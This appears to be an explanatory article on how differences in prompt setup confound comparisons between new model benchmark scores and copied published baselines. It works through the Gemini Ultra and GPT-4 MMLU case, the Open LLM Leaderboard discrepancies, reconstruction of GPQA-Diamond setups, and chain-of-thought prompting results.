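# Prompt differences as a confound when new model results are compared with published baselines on reasoning benchmarks

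## How a change of prompt can look like a better model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score on it is usually the percentage it gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models on tasks such as mathematics, science questions and abstract puzzles. The model receives each question in a prompt, which may also contain an instruction, a few solved questions to imitate or a request to reason step by step. A program then extracts the answer from the model's output. The prompt and the rule for extracting the answer together make up the prompt setup. The same model can get a different score when this setup changes.

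To show that a new model is an improvement, teams very often compare its score with a published baseline, which is an earlier model's score taken from an earlier publication. If the earlier publication used a different prompt, the prompt is a confound, a second difference that could explain a gap credited to the model. A reader who sees 90% for the new model and 86% for the old one will attribute the four points to the model, although some of them, or in a bad case all of them, may come from the different prompt.

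### Why authors copy baselines

The remedy is to run the old model again under the new prompt. Cost is one reason researchers skip this. MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has about 14,000 test questions. A setup that samples 32 answers to each question, as Google's did in the case below, needs about 450,000 model outputs for a single score. The labour can be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that the same open model gets noticeably different scores depending on which company hosts it, because some hosts cut answers short, return errors or allow less output than they advertise. An evaluator who wants to reproduce a known score has to keep experimenting until the results match.

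Researchers may also copy a published baseline because they can't run the model themselves, either because its developer announced it without releasing it or has since retired it. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so outsiders can no longer rerun one of the most copied baselines of its period.

Copying a published score is also faster than rerunning a model, which matters when a launch date is approaching. Google's *Introducing Gemini*, the launch post for the model discussed below, includes a chart comparing Gemini with GPT-4 and a note that Google calculated GPT-4's scores through the API only where reported ones were missing. This policy is defensible because a developer has good reason to get a high score from its own model, while a rival that reruns the model and reports a lower score may be suspected of not trying hard enough.

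OpenAI also compared results obtained with different prompts, though it disclosed the number of examples in each. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 96.3% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, with 25 worked examples in the prompt. The best outside language model listed for comparison, Google's PaLM, scored 85.2% with 8 examples. The 17 extra examples probably don't explain the 11-point gap, but these two scores alone aren't enough to rule that out.

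Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) concluded in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that model comparison has largely moved from the peer-reviewed literature to press releases and company blogs. They collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Anyone who wants to compare a rival's model on such a benchmark will often find no score in the rival's announcements, and has to look for one elsewhere or run the test.

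### Two ways to split one gap

Write S(m, p) for the score of model m under prompt setup p. A study that copies its baseline reports the gap

S(new, p_new) − S(old, p_old)

in which the model and the setup both change. To pull them apart, add and subtract the score that the old model would get under the new setup:

gap = [S(new, p_new) − S(old, p_new)] + [S(old, p_new) − S(old, p_old)]

The model effect here is S(new, p_new) − S(old, p_new), the difference between the two models' scores when both use the new setup. The rest of the reported difference is a prompt effect, the number of points the old model gains when tested with the new setup instead of its own.

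Nothing in the algebra favours that choice. One can just as well add and subtract the new model's score under the old setup:

gap = [S(new, p_old) − S(old, p_old)] + [S(new, p_new) − S(new, p_old)]

Now the model effect compares the two models under the old setup, and the prompt effect is what the new model gains from the change. Both equations are exact and both add up to the same published gap. They give the same model effect only when the change of setup is worth the same number of points to each model. Otherwise the two model effects differ by

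[S(new, p_new) − S(new, p_old)] − [S(old, p_new) − S(old, p_old)]

which is the new model's gain from the prompt minus the old model's. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. When it is large, "how much better is the new model?" has no answer until someone specifies a prompt.

A study that copies its baseline has only two of the four scores in these equations, S(new, p_new) and S(old, p_old), which are not enough to compute either split. Running the old model with p_new or the new model with p_old gives one split, and doing both gives both splits.

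### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

All four scores are available for a well-known comparison from December 2023. Both models are now outdated, but few developers have published all four scores for a headline claim, and these scores are very awkward for the claim they were meant to support.

When Google announced its Gemini models, its product page listed the largest, Gemini Ultra, at 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. An asterisk led to a note that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

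OpenAI and Google used very different prompting techniques. OpenAI had obtained 86.4% with few-shot prompting, placing five worked examples before each question. Google's headline figure came from an extended form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model wrote 32 separate chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer to pass a threshold, that answer counted. Otherwise, the program discarded all 32 and used the single answer that the model rated most likely, produced without any written reasoning. Google chose the threshold on a separate validation set and named the method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The sampling and the fallback rule are as much a part of the prompt setup as the wording.

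*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report for the launch, also includes the two scores that the product page left out. One is GPT-4's score with the 32-chain method, which Google measured through OpenAI's API in November 2023, and the other is Gemini Ultra's score with five examples.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 chains of thought, with fallback | 90.04 | 87.29 | 2.75 |
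| Five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| Gain from the 32-chain setup | 6.34 | 0.89 | 5.45 |

Gemini's advertised lead over GPT-4 is 3.64 points (90.04 − 86.4), but the two models were prompted differently. If both use Gemini's setup, Gemini leads by 2.75 points, about three quarters of the advertised lead, and the prompt accounts for the other 0.89. If both use GPT-4's setup, Gemini trails by 2.7 points, and the prompt accounts for 6.34. The prompt change therefore raises Gemini's score by 5.45 points more than GPT-4's, and this interaction is larger than the advertised lead. Averaging the two model effects puts Gemini about 0.03 points ahead, which doesn't match the result under either setup.

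The right comparison depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone willing to pay for 32 answers to every question had reason to prefer Gemini Ultra, but GPT-4 scored higher when each model gave a single answer after five examples. Google's advertisement compared scores across the two methods, and people noticed quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Gemini came out ahead only under the more complex method. The newsletter thezvi observed that GPT-4 had gained little from the 32 answers, while Gemini had started from a lower base.

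An appendix to the report also shows how much the comparison depended on the setup. With one most-likely answer per question and no chain of thought, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% and GPT-4 84.2%. With 32 chains and no fallback, Gemini scored 85.0% and GPT-4 about 87.3%. Adding the fallback raised Gemini to 90.0% but left GPT-4 at about 87.3%. Google tuned the threshold separately for each model, so GPT-4 was not tested with a setting chosen for Gemini. Still, Gemini's 2.75-point lead under "the same prompt" was a lead under a method that Google had introduced itself, and no other variant in the appendix put Gemini ahead.

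The copied 86.4% is OpenAI's score for the base model, meaning GPT-4 after its initial training on text but before any further training to follow instructions. The GPT-4 that Google reached through the API in November was presumably a later version with that further training. If so, the GPT-4 column in the table above combines results from two versions of the model, which may partly explain why Google's own single-answer run of GPT-4 scored 2.2 points below OpenAI's published figure. Using Google's single-answer runs for both models reduces Gemini's deficit under the simpler setup from 2.7 points to 0.2 and the interaction from 5.45 to 2.9, so roughly half of the disagreement between the two splits depends on the copied figure.

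Google's main results table, which compares Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on nine text benchmarks, allows a rough check on how much the borrowing mattered elsewhere. Google ran GPT-4 itself on four of them because it had no OpenAI figure to use, and Gemini Ultra leads by 0.3 to 1.0 points in these matched runs. On the other five, where the advertised GPT-4 figure is OpenAI's, Gemini Ultra's results range from 7.5 points behind to 7.4 points ahead. The borrowed figures may explain the wider range, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the benchmarks test different skills and Google suspected that training data had affected the 7.5-point loss.

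The report's text and table differ on how the models were prompted on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The text describes Gemini's 94.4% and the previous best of 92% as results of "the same prompting technique". In the table, Gemini's score comes from a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's comes from five-example chain of thought, with no vote mentioned.

### Microsoft's reply and Lambert's objection

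A week after the Gemini launch, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded with a better prompt for GPT-4. *Steering at the Frontier* reported that GPT-4 scored 90.10% on MMLU with this prompt, compared with 90.04% for Gemini Ultra. The 0.06-point difference is about eight questions out of 14,000, well within sampling error.

The prompt extended Medprompt, a method that Microsoft researchers built for medical exams. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) describes how Medprompt works. For each new question, a program finds the most similar questions in a store of solved ones and adds them to the prompt as worked examples. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in these examples, and the researchers discarded those that ended in a wrong answer. The program then asks the model the question several times with the answer options shuffled, and takes a majority vote.

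GPT-4 reached 89.1% with five such calls per question and 89.56% with twenty. To beat Google's score, Microsoft made Medprompt+, which adds a simpler kind of prompt and a policy for combining the two sets of answers. GPT-4 controls part of that policy, which also uses the model's confidence in each candidate answer. The public API did not yet expose those confidence values, so outsiders could not immediately repeat the record run. Microsoft said the whole effort took "just a couple of days".

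Microsoft credited prompting alone for the rise from 86.4% to 90.10%, a gain of 3.7 points and slightly more than the lead Google had advertised. The true prompt effect is less certain, because the two scores may come from different versions of the model. Microsoft's chart labels both scores GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, but OpenAI had published the 86.4% that March for the original base model. The other results raise the same doubt. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google had measured GPT-4 at 52.9% with four examples, and Microsoft measured it at 68.42% with none. Removing four examples seems unlikely to have added 15 points, and a newer model under the old name would explain more of the gain. In the notation above, m has to stand for one particular version of a model, or the effect of changing versions will be counted as part of the prompt effect.

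Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the whole exchange in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*. He asked what Gemini Ultra would score with Microsoft's prompt, which Microsoft could not know because it had no access to the model. Lambert argued that without access, the numbers were "marketing, not science" and a fair comparison was impossible.

The argument holds against Microsoft. Microsoft had S(GPT-4, Medprompt+) and a copied S(Gemini Ultra, 32 chains), but not S(Gemini Ultra, Medprompt+). Nobody could have estimated that missing score from GPT-4's improvement, because on Google's figures the same change of setup had just raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.34 points and GPT-4's by 0.89. Microsoft did show, more narrowly but still usefully, that a different prompt could raise the score of a model sold as GPT-4 well above the 86.4% on Google's page.

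Lambert made the same charge against Google, saying it compared scores without being able to evaluate its competitor's model. He overreached, because Google had run GPT-4 itself and published the result. Google's fault was to advertise a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 when its own report included 87.29% from the matching setup. Lambert also described Gemini's setup as "32-shot", as if the prompt had held 32 worked examples, when the 32 referred to sampled chains of thought. If a specialist could misread the label, few readers of the launch page can have known what they were comparing.

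### When the prompt hides a gain

In the Gemini case the setups favoured the new model, but they can also favour the old one and make a real improvement look small or disappear. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which means it is trained to reason at length before answering without being asked to. In the sequel to Medprompt, Nori and colleagues tested it with a plain zero-shot prompt, one with no worked examples, and compared it with earlier GPT-4 results, which they marked as copied. On the clinical-knowledge part of MMLU, o1-preview scored 93.6% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 95.8%. As a comparison of models, this looks like a 2.2-point decline. But the original GPT-4 had scored 86.0% with no examples, so under roughly matched prompts the newer model was 7.6 points ahead.

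On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain prompt, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% with Medprompt. The difference in prompts does little to weaken the claim that o1-preview is better on this benchmark, because it favored GPT-4 Turbo. Giving o1-preview worked examples too would not have made the comparison fairer, since five of them lowered its MedQA score. The effect of a prompt can differ between models in direction as well as size.

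The effect of a prompt change can also be too small to detect. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions, with various prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Epoch judges that the prompt now typically matters little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one, and much more on tasks where the model acts over many steps. When two results come from different prompts, the prompts may therefore explain some of the gap, but the size of that effect has to be measured.

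Low scores need the same caution as narrow leads. When a model fails nearly every item, readers easily take the failure for a fixed limit of the model, and later papers that copy the score as a baseline repeat that impression even if the setup caused much of the failure. The problem persists in 2026. In March, Chollet (2026) put the leading systems below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after a change in how the surrounding software kept the model's earlier reasoning and moves.

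## Finding out how the published baseline was prompted

Researchers can't tell how much of a score gap comes from the prompt unless they know how the baseline was prompted. Published scores rarely come with the full text the model received, so researchers usually have to reconstruct it. It makes sense to start with the steps that take the least effort. They can first read the paper, including its appendices and footnotes, and then find the evaluation code and its version. Next, they can list every part of the setup, mark what is still unknown, and ask the authors about it. The last step is to run the old model and check whether it reproduces the published score.

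GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions that Epoch AI used in the test mentioned above, is a good worked example because the questions and their four answer options are fixed, so an evaluator only has to write the text around them and choose the settings. Small score differences also matter on it now. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% and the nearest rival model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has 95.3%, a gap of about two questions.

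### The appendix and the footnotes

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced that reasoning model, discloses enough to rebuild most of its GPQA-Diamond setup. DeepSeek took the prompt from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public evaluation library. It sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (higher values make word choice more random) and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely words. It capped each output at 32,768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and averaged over 64 answers to each question.

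Footnotes are also worth checking, since authors tend to put exceptions there. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) says in a footnote to one customer-service benchmark that GPT-5.1 received a short extra prompt "to improve its performance". GPT-5.1 still scored lower than the older GPT-5 (95.6% versus 96.7%), but anyone who copies the 95.6% into a new table also copies the effect of that prompt.

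In the simple-evals results table, the column for MATH, a set of competition problems, combines scores from two test sets, because OpenAI switched to a newer 500-question version starting with o1. The new set is meant to be statistically similar to the old one, so the switch probably changes scores little, but OpenAI mentions it only in a footnote. In another footnote, OpenAI notes a "tweak" to the pattern that finds the answer letter in GPQA outputs.

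### The code and its version

If the paper names a library, the next place to look is the library's code. Epoch AI compared how four public libraries run GPQA-Diamond and found that they differ in the instruction, the default temperature and the system message, a separate text before the question that sets the model's general role.

| Library | Instruction | System message | Default temperature |
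|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer; a cue to think step by step follows the options | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking, then the letter on the last line in a fixed format | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Puts the question first, then asks for the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
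| openbench (Groq) | Same as simple-evals, but without the request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Two of these libraries come from OpenAI, and they differ in every column. Two models evaluated with simple-evals may still have received different text, because the library sends most of OpenAI's older models a one-line system message and two Claude models a long one.

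The range of 74% to 80% that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss was not statistically significant, since a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points (√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03). But a test this small would also miss a real effect of two or three points, and the leading models now differ by less than that.

If a paper names only the library, the version is also unknown. Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, gives each task a label such as 2-B under its *Task Versioning* rules. The number goes up when a change to the prompt, scoring, data or settings could make new results non-comparable with old ones. The letter changes when users have to call the task differently. Scores from 2-A and 2-B should therefore be comparable, but scores from versions 1 and 2 may not be. Where a library has no such labels, the commit hash identifies the exact state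 of the code.

A version label helps only if somebody recorded it with the score. The model results on Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page date from December 2025, two months before the first entry in the task's changelog.

### An inventory of the setup

The reader can list each part of the setup from the paper and the code, and note how firmly each part is known. The table below does this for DeepSeek-R1's score on GPQA-Diamond.

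| Part | What to record | DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Exact text, or none | None, if DeepSeek followed the library's rule for reasoning models | Inferred |
| Instruction | Exact wording and position | The simple-evals wording | Stated by reference |
| Worked examples | Number, source and order | None, since the library uses zero-shot prompts | Inferred |
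| Chat template | Markers and roles around the message | Presumably the template released with the model | To confirm |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Stated |
| Output limit | Maximum tokens, including reasoning | 32,768 | Stated |
| Samples and voting | Answers per question; average or vote | 64 answers, averaged | Stated |
| Answer extraction | The rule, and what happens when it finds nothing | Perhaps the simple-evals pattern | To confirm |
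| Retained context | What carries over from earlier calls | None, since each question stands alone | Inferred |

The answer extraction method needs to be confirmed because DeepSeek mentions taking prompts from simple-evals, but may not have used its code for extracting answers. That code can affect the score more than the prompt does. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same outputs scored from 54.59% to 90.37% under three extraction rules.

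The rules differ between GPQA implementations too. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code of several libraries to work out how each would score an answer that hedges between options. In simple-evals, the search for a letter fails and the question counts as wrong. The lm-evaluation-harness variant they describe compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and uses no written answer, so the same model could still be marked correct. However, the lm-evaluation-harness prompt in Epoch AI's comparison includes an instruction to think step by step, which makes sense only if the model writes a response. The library has several GPQA tasks, so a paper has to name the one it used.

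An output limit that suits one model may be too low for another. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper GPQA-Diamond run, so reusing DeepSeek's cap for that model could cut off its reasoning and cause unfinished answers to be marked wrong.

The entry for retained context can stay blank for single-question tests like this one, but it matters when a model acts over many steps, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) counts building the context, summarizing it and parsing the output as part of the harness, not the model. For multi-step benchmarks, the inventory should record which earlier moves and reasoning stay in the prompt, and what the software does when they no longer fit.

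Models with adjustable reasoning effort need one more row, for the effort setting. OpenAI published a GPQA-Diamond score of 88.1% for GPT-5.1 at high effort, while Inspect Evals lists 65.2%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, and the run command that Inspect Evals documents sets no effort level. The test took GPT-5.1 about two minutes and Gemini 3 Pro 70 minutes. This suggests that most of the 23-point difference comes from the default effort setting. The prompt wording might also have contributed. The documentation lists chain-of-thought prompting as on by default, but its sample prompt allows only the answer letter in the response.

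If the evaluators used lm-evaluation-harness, much of the inventory can come from one file. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists the file's fields, which cover the instruction, the number of worked examples, the data they come from, whether they are drawn at random or taken from the start of that data, the generation settings, the number of repeats and the filters that clean up the answer. The file doesn't include the system message or the chat template, which the evaluator sets when starting the run. The evaluator can also override the temperature then, so the exact run command is worth finding too.

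A comparison should show which parts of the baseline's prompt are unknown. The results table in simple-evals has a prompt column, which reads "unknown" for all ten models whose scores OpenAI copied from elsewhere. That is more honest than omitting the column, but one of those entries could have been filled in, at least in part, from Google's technical report, which gives Gemini Ultra's 83.7% on MMLU as a five-example score. A table should distinguish "not stated in the paper or the code" from "not yet checked", because only the first is a reason to email the authors.

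Some evaluators publish their prompts, so readers can copy the setup instead of reconstructing it. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers used non-standard prompting for their MMLU scores, citing Gemini Ultra as an example, and released every raw prompt and prediction from its own runs. Epoch AI lets readers see every exchange with the model in the log of each GPQA-Diamond run.

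### MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

The best-known reconstruction of this kind began in 2023, when users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while the LLaMA team had adapted the original code from the Berkeley group that created MMLU. Stanford's HELM project had a third implementation, and Hugging Face ran all three on the same eight models.

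The three prompts looked almost identical, and each included five worked examples. Berkeley and Stanford opened with a line naming the exam's subject, which EleutherAI left out. Stanford and EleutherAI put "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI also put "Choices:" before the options.

The scoring rules differed more. Berkeley's code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, even if some other word was more probable. Stanford's code required the model to generate the right letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and the full text of the option.

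| MMLU accuracy (%) | Berkeley | Stanford | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with Berkeley's code and loses to it by 3.9 with EleutherAI's. Switching from Berkeley's code to EleutherAI's lowers the strongest model's score by almost 15 points and raises the scores of the three weakest by between 7 and 10. A model that hasn't learned to connect an answer with its letter may still assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the wrong ones, which would explain the weakest models' gains. Because the scores change by different amounts and in different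 directions, no fixed correction could convert one codebase's results into another's.

Hugging Face changed the wording and the scoring rule together, so we can't fully separate their effects using its figures. The scoring of complete answers is the more likely cause, though, because the Berkeley and Stanford scores never differ by more than 2.4 points despite small differences in wording. EleutherAI's contributors then revised the harness to match Berkeley's numbers, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. A score labelled "MMLU, lm-evaluation-harness" can therefore come from either version, and scores from the two versions may be 15 points apart.

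The same kind of mismatch still happens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes an MMLU experiment in which one model scored between 75.2% and 77.2% in three configurations but 21.1% in a fourth, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fourth configuration applied a chat template and checked for the answer letter at the first position of the reply. A published baseline below chance usually points to a fault in the format. For example, Epoch AI measured Yi-34B-Chat at 15% on GPQA-Diamond because the model so often failed to give its answer in the required form.

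### Asking the authors

Hugging Face solved its puzzle partly by examining code and partly by putting questions to three members of the LLaMA team, with help from a colleague on the Falcon team. Asking directly can save days of guessing, but the question should be specific. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who had measured Gemini models 3 to 4 points below Google's published 82.8% and 86.4% asked how Google had run the test, and whether it had used a different prompt, given the models access to tools or picked the best of several answers. It would be easier to fulfil a request for one complete prompt, exactly as the model received it, with the raw output and the grade. That record would establish the system message, instruction, examples and extraction rule. One more line could give the sampling settings and the number of answers per question.

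### Does the published number come back?

The last step is to run the reconstructed setup several times on the same version of the old model, because scores vary between runs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) includes repeated GPQA-Diamond runs of one model under one setup. The first run scored 62.1% and the nineteenth 75.8%, while the average over 64 runs was 67.4%. Someone with only one of these runs could reject a correct reconstruction or accept a wrong one. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond.

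A score that matches the published one is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the reconstructed setup is right, because different setups can produce nearly the same score. DeepSeek published 71.5% for R1, for example, and Epoch AI measured 71.7% with its own prompt, an empty system message and the API's default temperature. This matters less for the comparison than it seems to, because a score that barely changes between two setups is a safer baseline than one that depends on a single prompt.

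Epoch AI made the same check for eight models, each from a different developer, and found no significant differences from the published scores. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. This is evidence against widespread inflation on GPQA-Diamond. But six of the eight published scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, and because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, a published score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significantly different. The check could therefore have missed prompt effects as large as many advertised leads.

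Checking several scores together can show whether reruns tend to fall above or below the published results. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, compares 18 published scores of rival models with its own reruns. The median difference is about two points. Two programming scores differ by about 13 points, and the paper's notes on the rivals' setups suggest reasons: one rival's developers had used different generation settings and an extra clean-up step, and the other's had scored 378 problems instead of 500. The median does not show that all four reruns of a model called CoDA scored below its published results, by 1.4 to 5 points. On one programming test, a small dQwen3.5 model beats CoDA's rerun score by 0.4 points but trails its published score by 1.0.

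People who can't reproduce a published score naturally change parts of the setup until they can, and they can easily fool themselves this way. Xceron (2025), a contributor to openbench, wanted the library to reproduce OpenAI's GPQA-Diamond score for the smaller gpt-oss model, about 66 to 67%. The library's existing setup gave 61.7%. Removing the system message and raising the temperature to 1.0 gave 64.7%. But the two averages, each over four runs, had standard errors of 3.0 and 4.7 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be noise. Because both changes were made together, nobody could tell which one had helped. A maintainer then noticed that OpenAI shuffled the answer options between repeats and openbench did not. The maintainer asked for a separate variant so that the old task would stay comparable over time, and Xceron agreed.

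Some failures to reproduce a published score remain unexplained. Anthropic published 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the evaluation settings differed but could not find the cause, because developers often don't report their prompt and temperature. Later authors had the same trouble with a published score for Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral.

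A failure like this shows that the published score didn't come from the setup the checker ran, but it doesn't show that the developer inflated the score. The checker may have missed an instruction, tested another version under the same name or used a faulty host. Epoch AI found one host where gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort because the correct setting never reached the model. Any of these faults could account for part of the difference in scores, so the failure doesn't show how large the prompt's effect was.

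An unexplained gap between published scores for the same model limits what anyone can claim with a copied number. Suppose a new model scores 60% on GPQA-Diamond under Epoch AI's setup. That is 5 points below the score Anthropic announced for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 points above the score Epoch AI measured for it. Until someone explains the 10-point gap between those two scores, only the comparison with Epoch AI's score holds the setup fixed.

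## Checking worked examples and instructions to reason step by step

After reconstructing the baseline's prompt, researchers have to decide which of its differences from their own could have changed the score. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step are the first things to check, since Stanford researchers traced most of the gain from better prompts to chain-of-thought prompting. Both are easy to spot, but their effect is harder to predict because the kind of examples that tripled one model's score in 2022 lowers the scores of some newer models.

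A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out its steps before giving a final answer can therefore use each written result in the next step. An instruction such as "think step by step" can get a model to work the problem out instead of answering immediately. Worked examples can do the same, but the model also tends to copy their format, length and style. Copying the format helps when the scoring program looks for the answer in a particular place, but copying the length or style can hurt if the model would have written a better solution in its own way.

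### The 2022 experiments

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model's answer can change when the examples in the prompt include reasoning. One test question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt's example had only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also included the reasoning, the model subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9.

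The researchers wrote out the reasoning for eight examples and tested several models on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 15.6 | 46.9 | 31.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 39.0 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | 43.4 |

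These models are obsolete, but the table shows how badly a copied baseline can mislead. GPT-3 scored 15.6% with answer-only examples and LaMDA scored 14.3% with reasoning examples, so comparing those two scores would make the models look about equal. With reasoning examples for both, GPT-3 led by 32.6 points. Reasoning examples lowered the accuracy of very small models. The smallest LaMDA fell from 2.6% to 0.4%, and the researchers noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

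To find out why the reasoning steps helped, Wei and colleagues tried three substitutes on LaMDA and PaLM. Having the model write only an equation before its answer did little for GSM8K accuracy. Having it write a row of dots as long as the equation, to add tokens without the content, left accuracy about where it was with answer-only examples. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Someone checking a baseline should therefore look at whether the prompt requests the explanation before or after the answer. The two prompts aren't equivalent, although a paper might describe both as prompting for reasoning.

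The number of examples doesn't identify a prompt either. On a task about tracking whether a coin is still heads up, reasoning examples written by one of the paper's authors gave 99.6% accuracy, examples by another gave 71.4%, and answer-only examples gave 50.0%. The arithmetic results varied less, and every author's reasoning examples scored well above the answer-only ones.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then got much of the same gain without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and sent all of this text back to the model with a short request for the final answer. On GSM8K this raised text-davinci-002's score from 10.4% to 40.7%. In the same tests, Wei and colleagues' eight reasoning examples scored higher, at 48.7%, and combining them with the phrase gave 51.5%, the best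 result from a simple prompt for this model in 2022. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting became the usual way to report a mathematics score.

The two papers also happen to report results for text-davinci-002 with the same eight examples and with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Wei and colleagues reported 46.9% and Kojima and colleagues 48.7%, a difference of about 23 questions out of 1,300. Their rules for extracting the answer from the model's output may have differed, or OpenAI may have changed the model it served under that name.

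### Models that do worse with examples

Developers have since trained models on large numbers of step-by-step solutions, and many models now write out their reasoning without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models still benefit from worked examples. It used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, and two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

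Each model received the GSM8K test questions with several different prompts. The simplest was the bare question. Another added "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply. The few-shot prompts included between 1 and 16 solved problems, drawn at random from GSM8K's training questions. Some used the dataset's human-written solutions, with or without an instruction about the answer format. Others used the tested model's own solutions, written either freely or after the step-by-step phrase, and included only those that ended in the right answer.

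Each few-shot score is an average over ten runs with different seeds. The models always picked the most likely next token, so the seeds changed which examples appeared in the prompt. The table gives each model's best score for each kind of prompt, whatever the number of examples.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
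| Dataset examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Model's own examples, written freely | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Model's own examples, written after the phrase | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral lost almost ten points when its prompt included examples from the dataset, even with the most favourable number of examples and method of extracting answers. Llama gained 13 points from them. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with these examples as 83.4%, but the results table includes 87.6%, only a point below its score with the bare question, so Qwen's drop was smaller than the text suggests.

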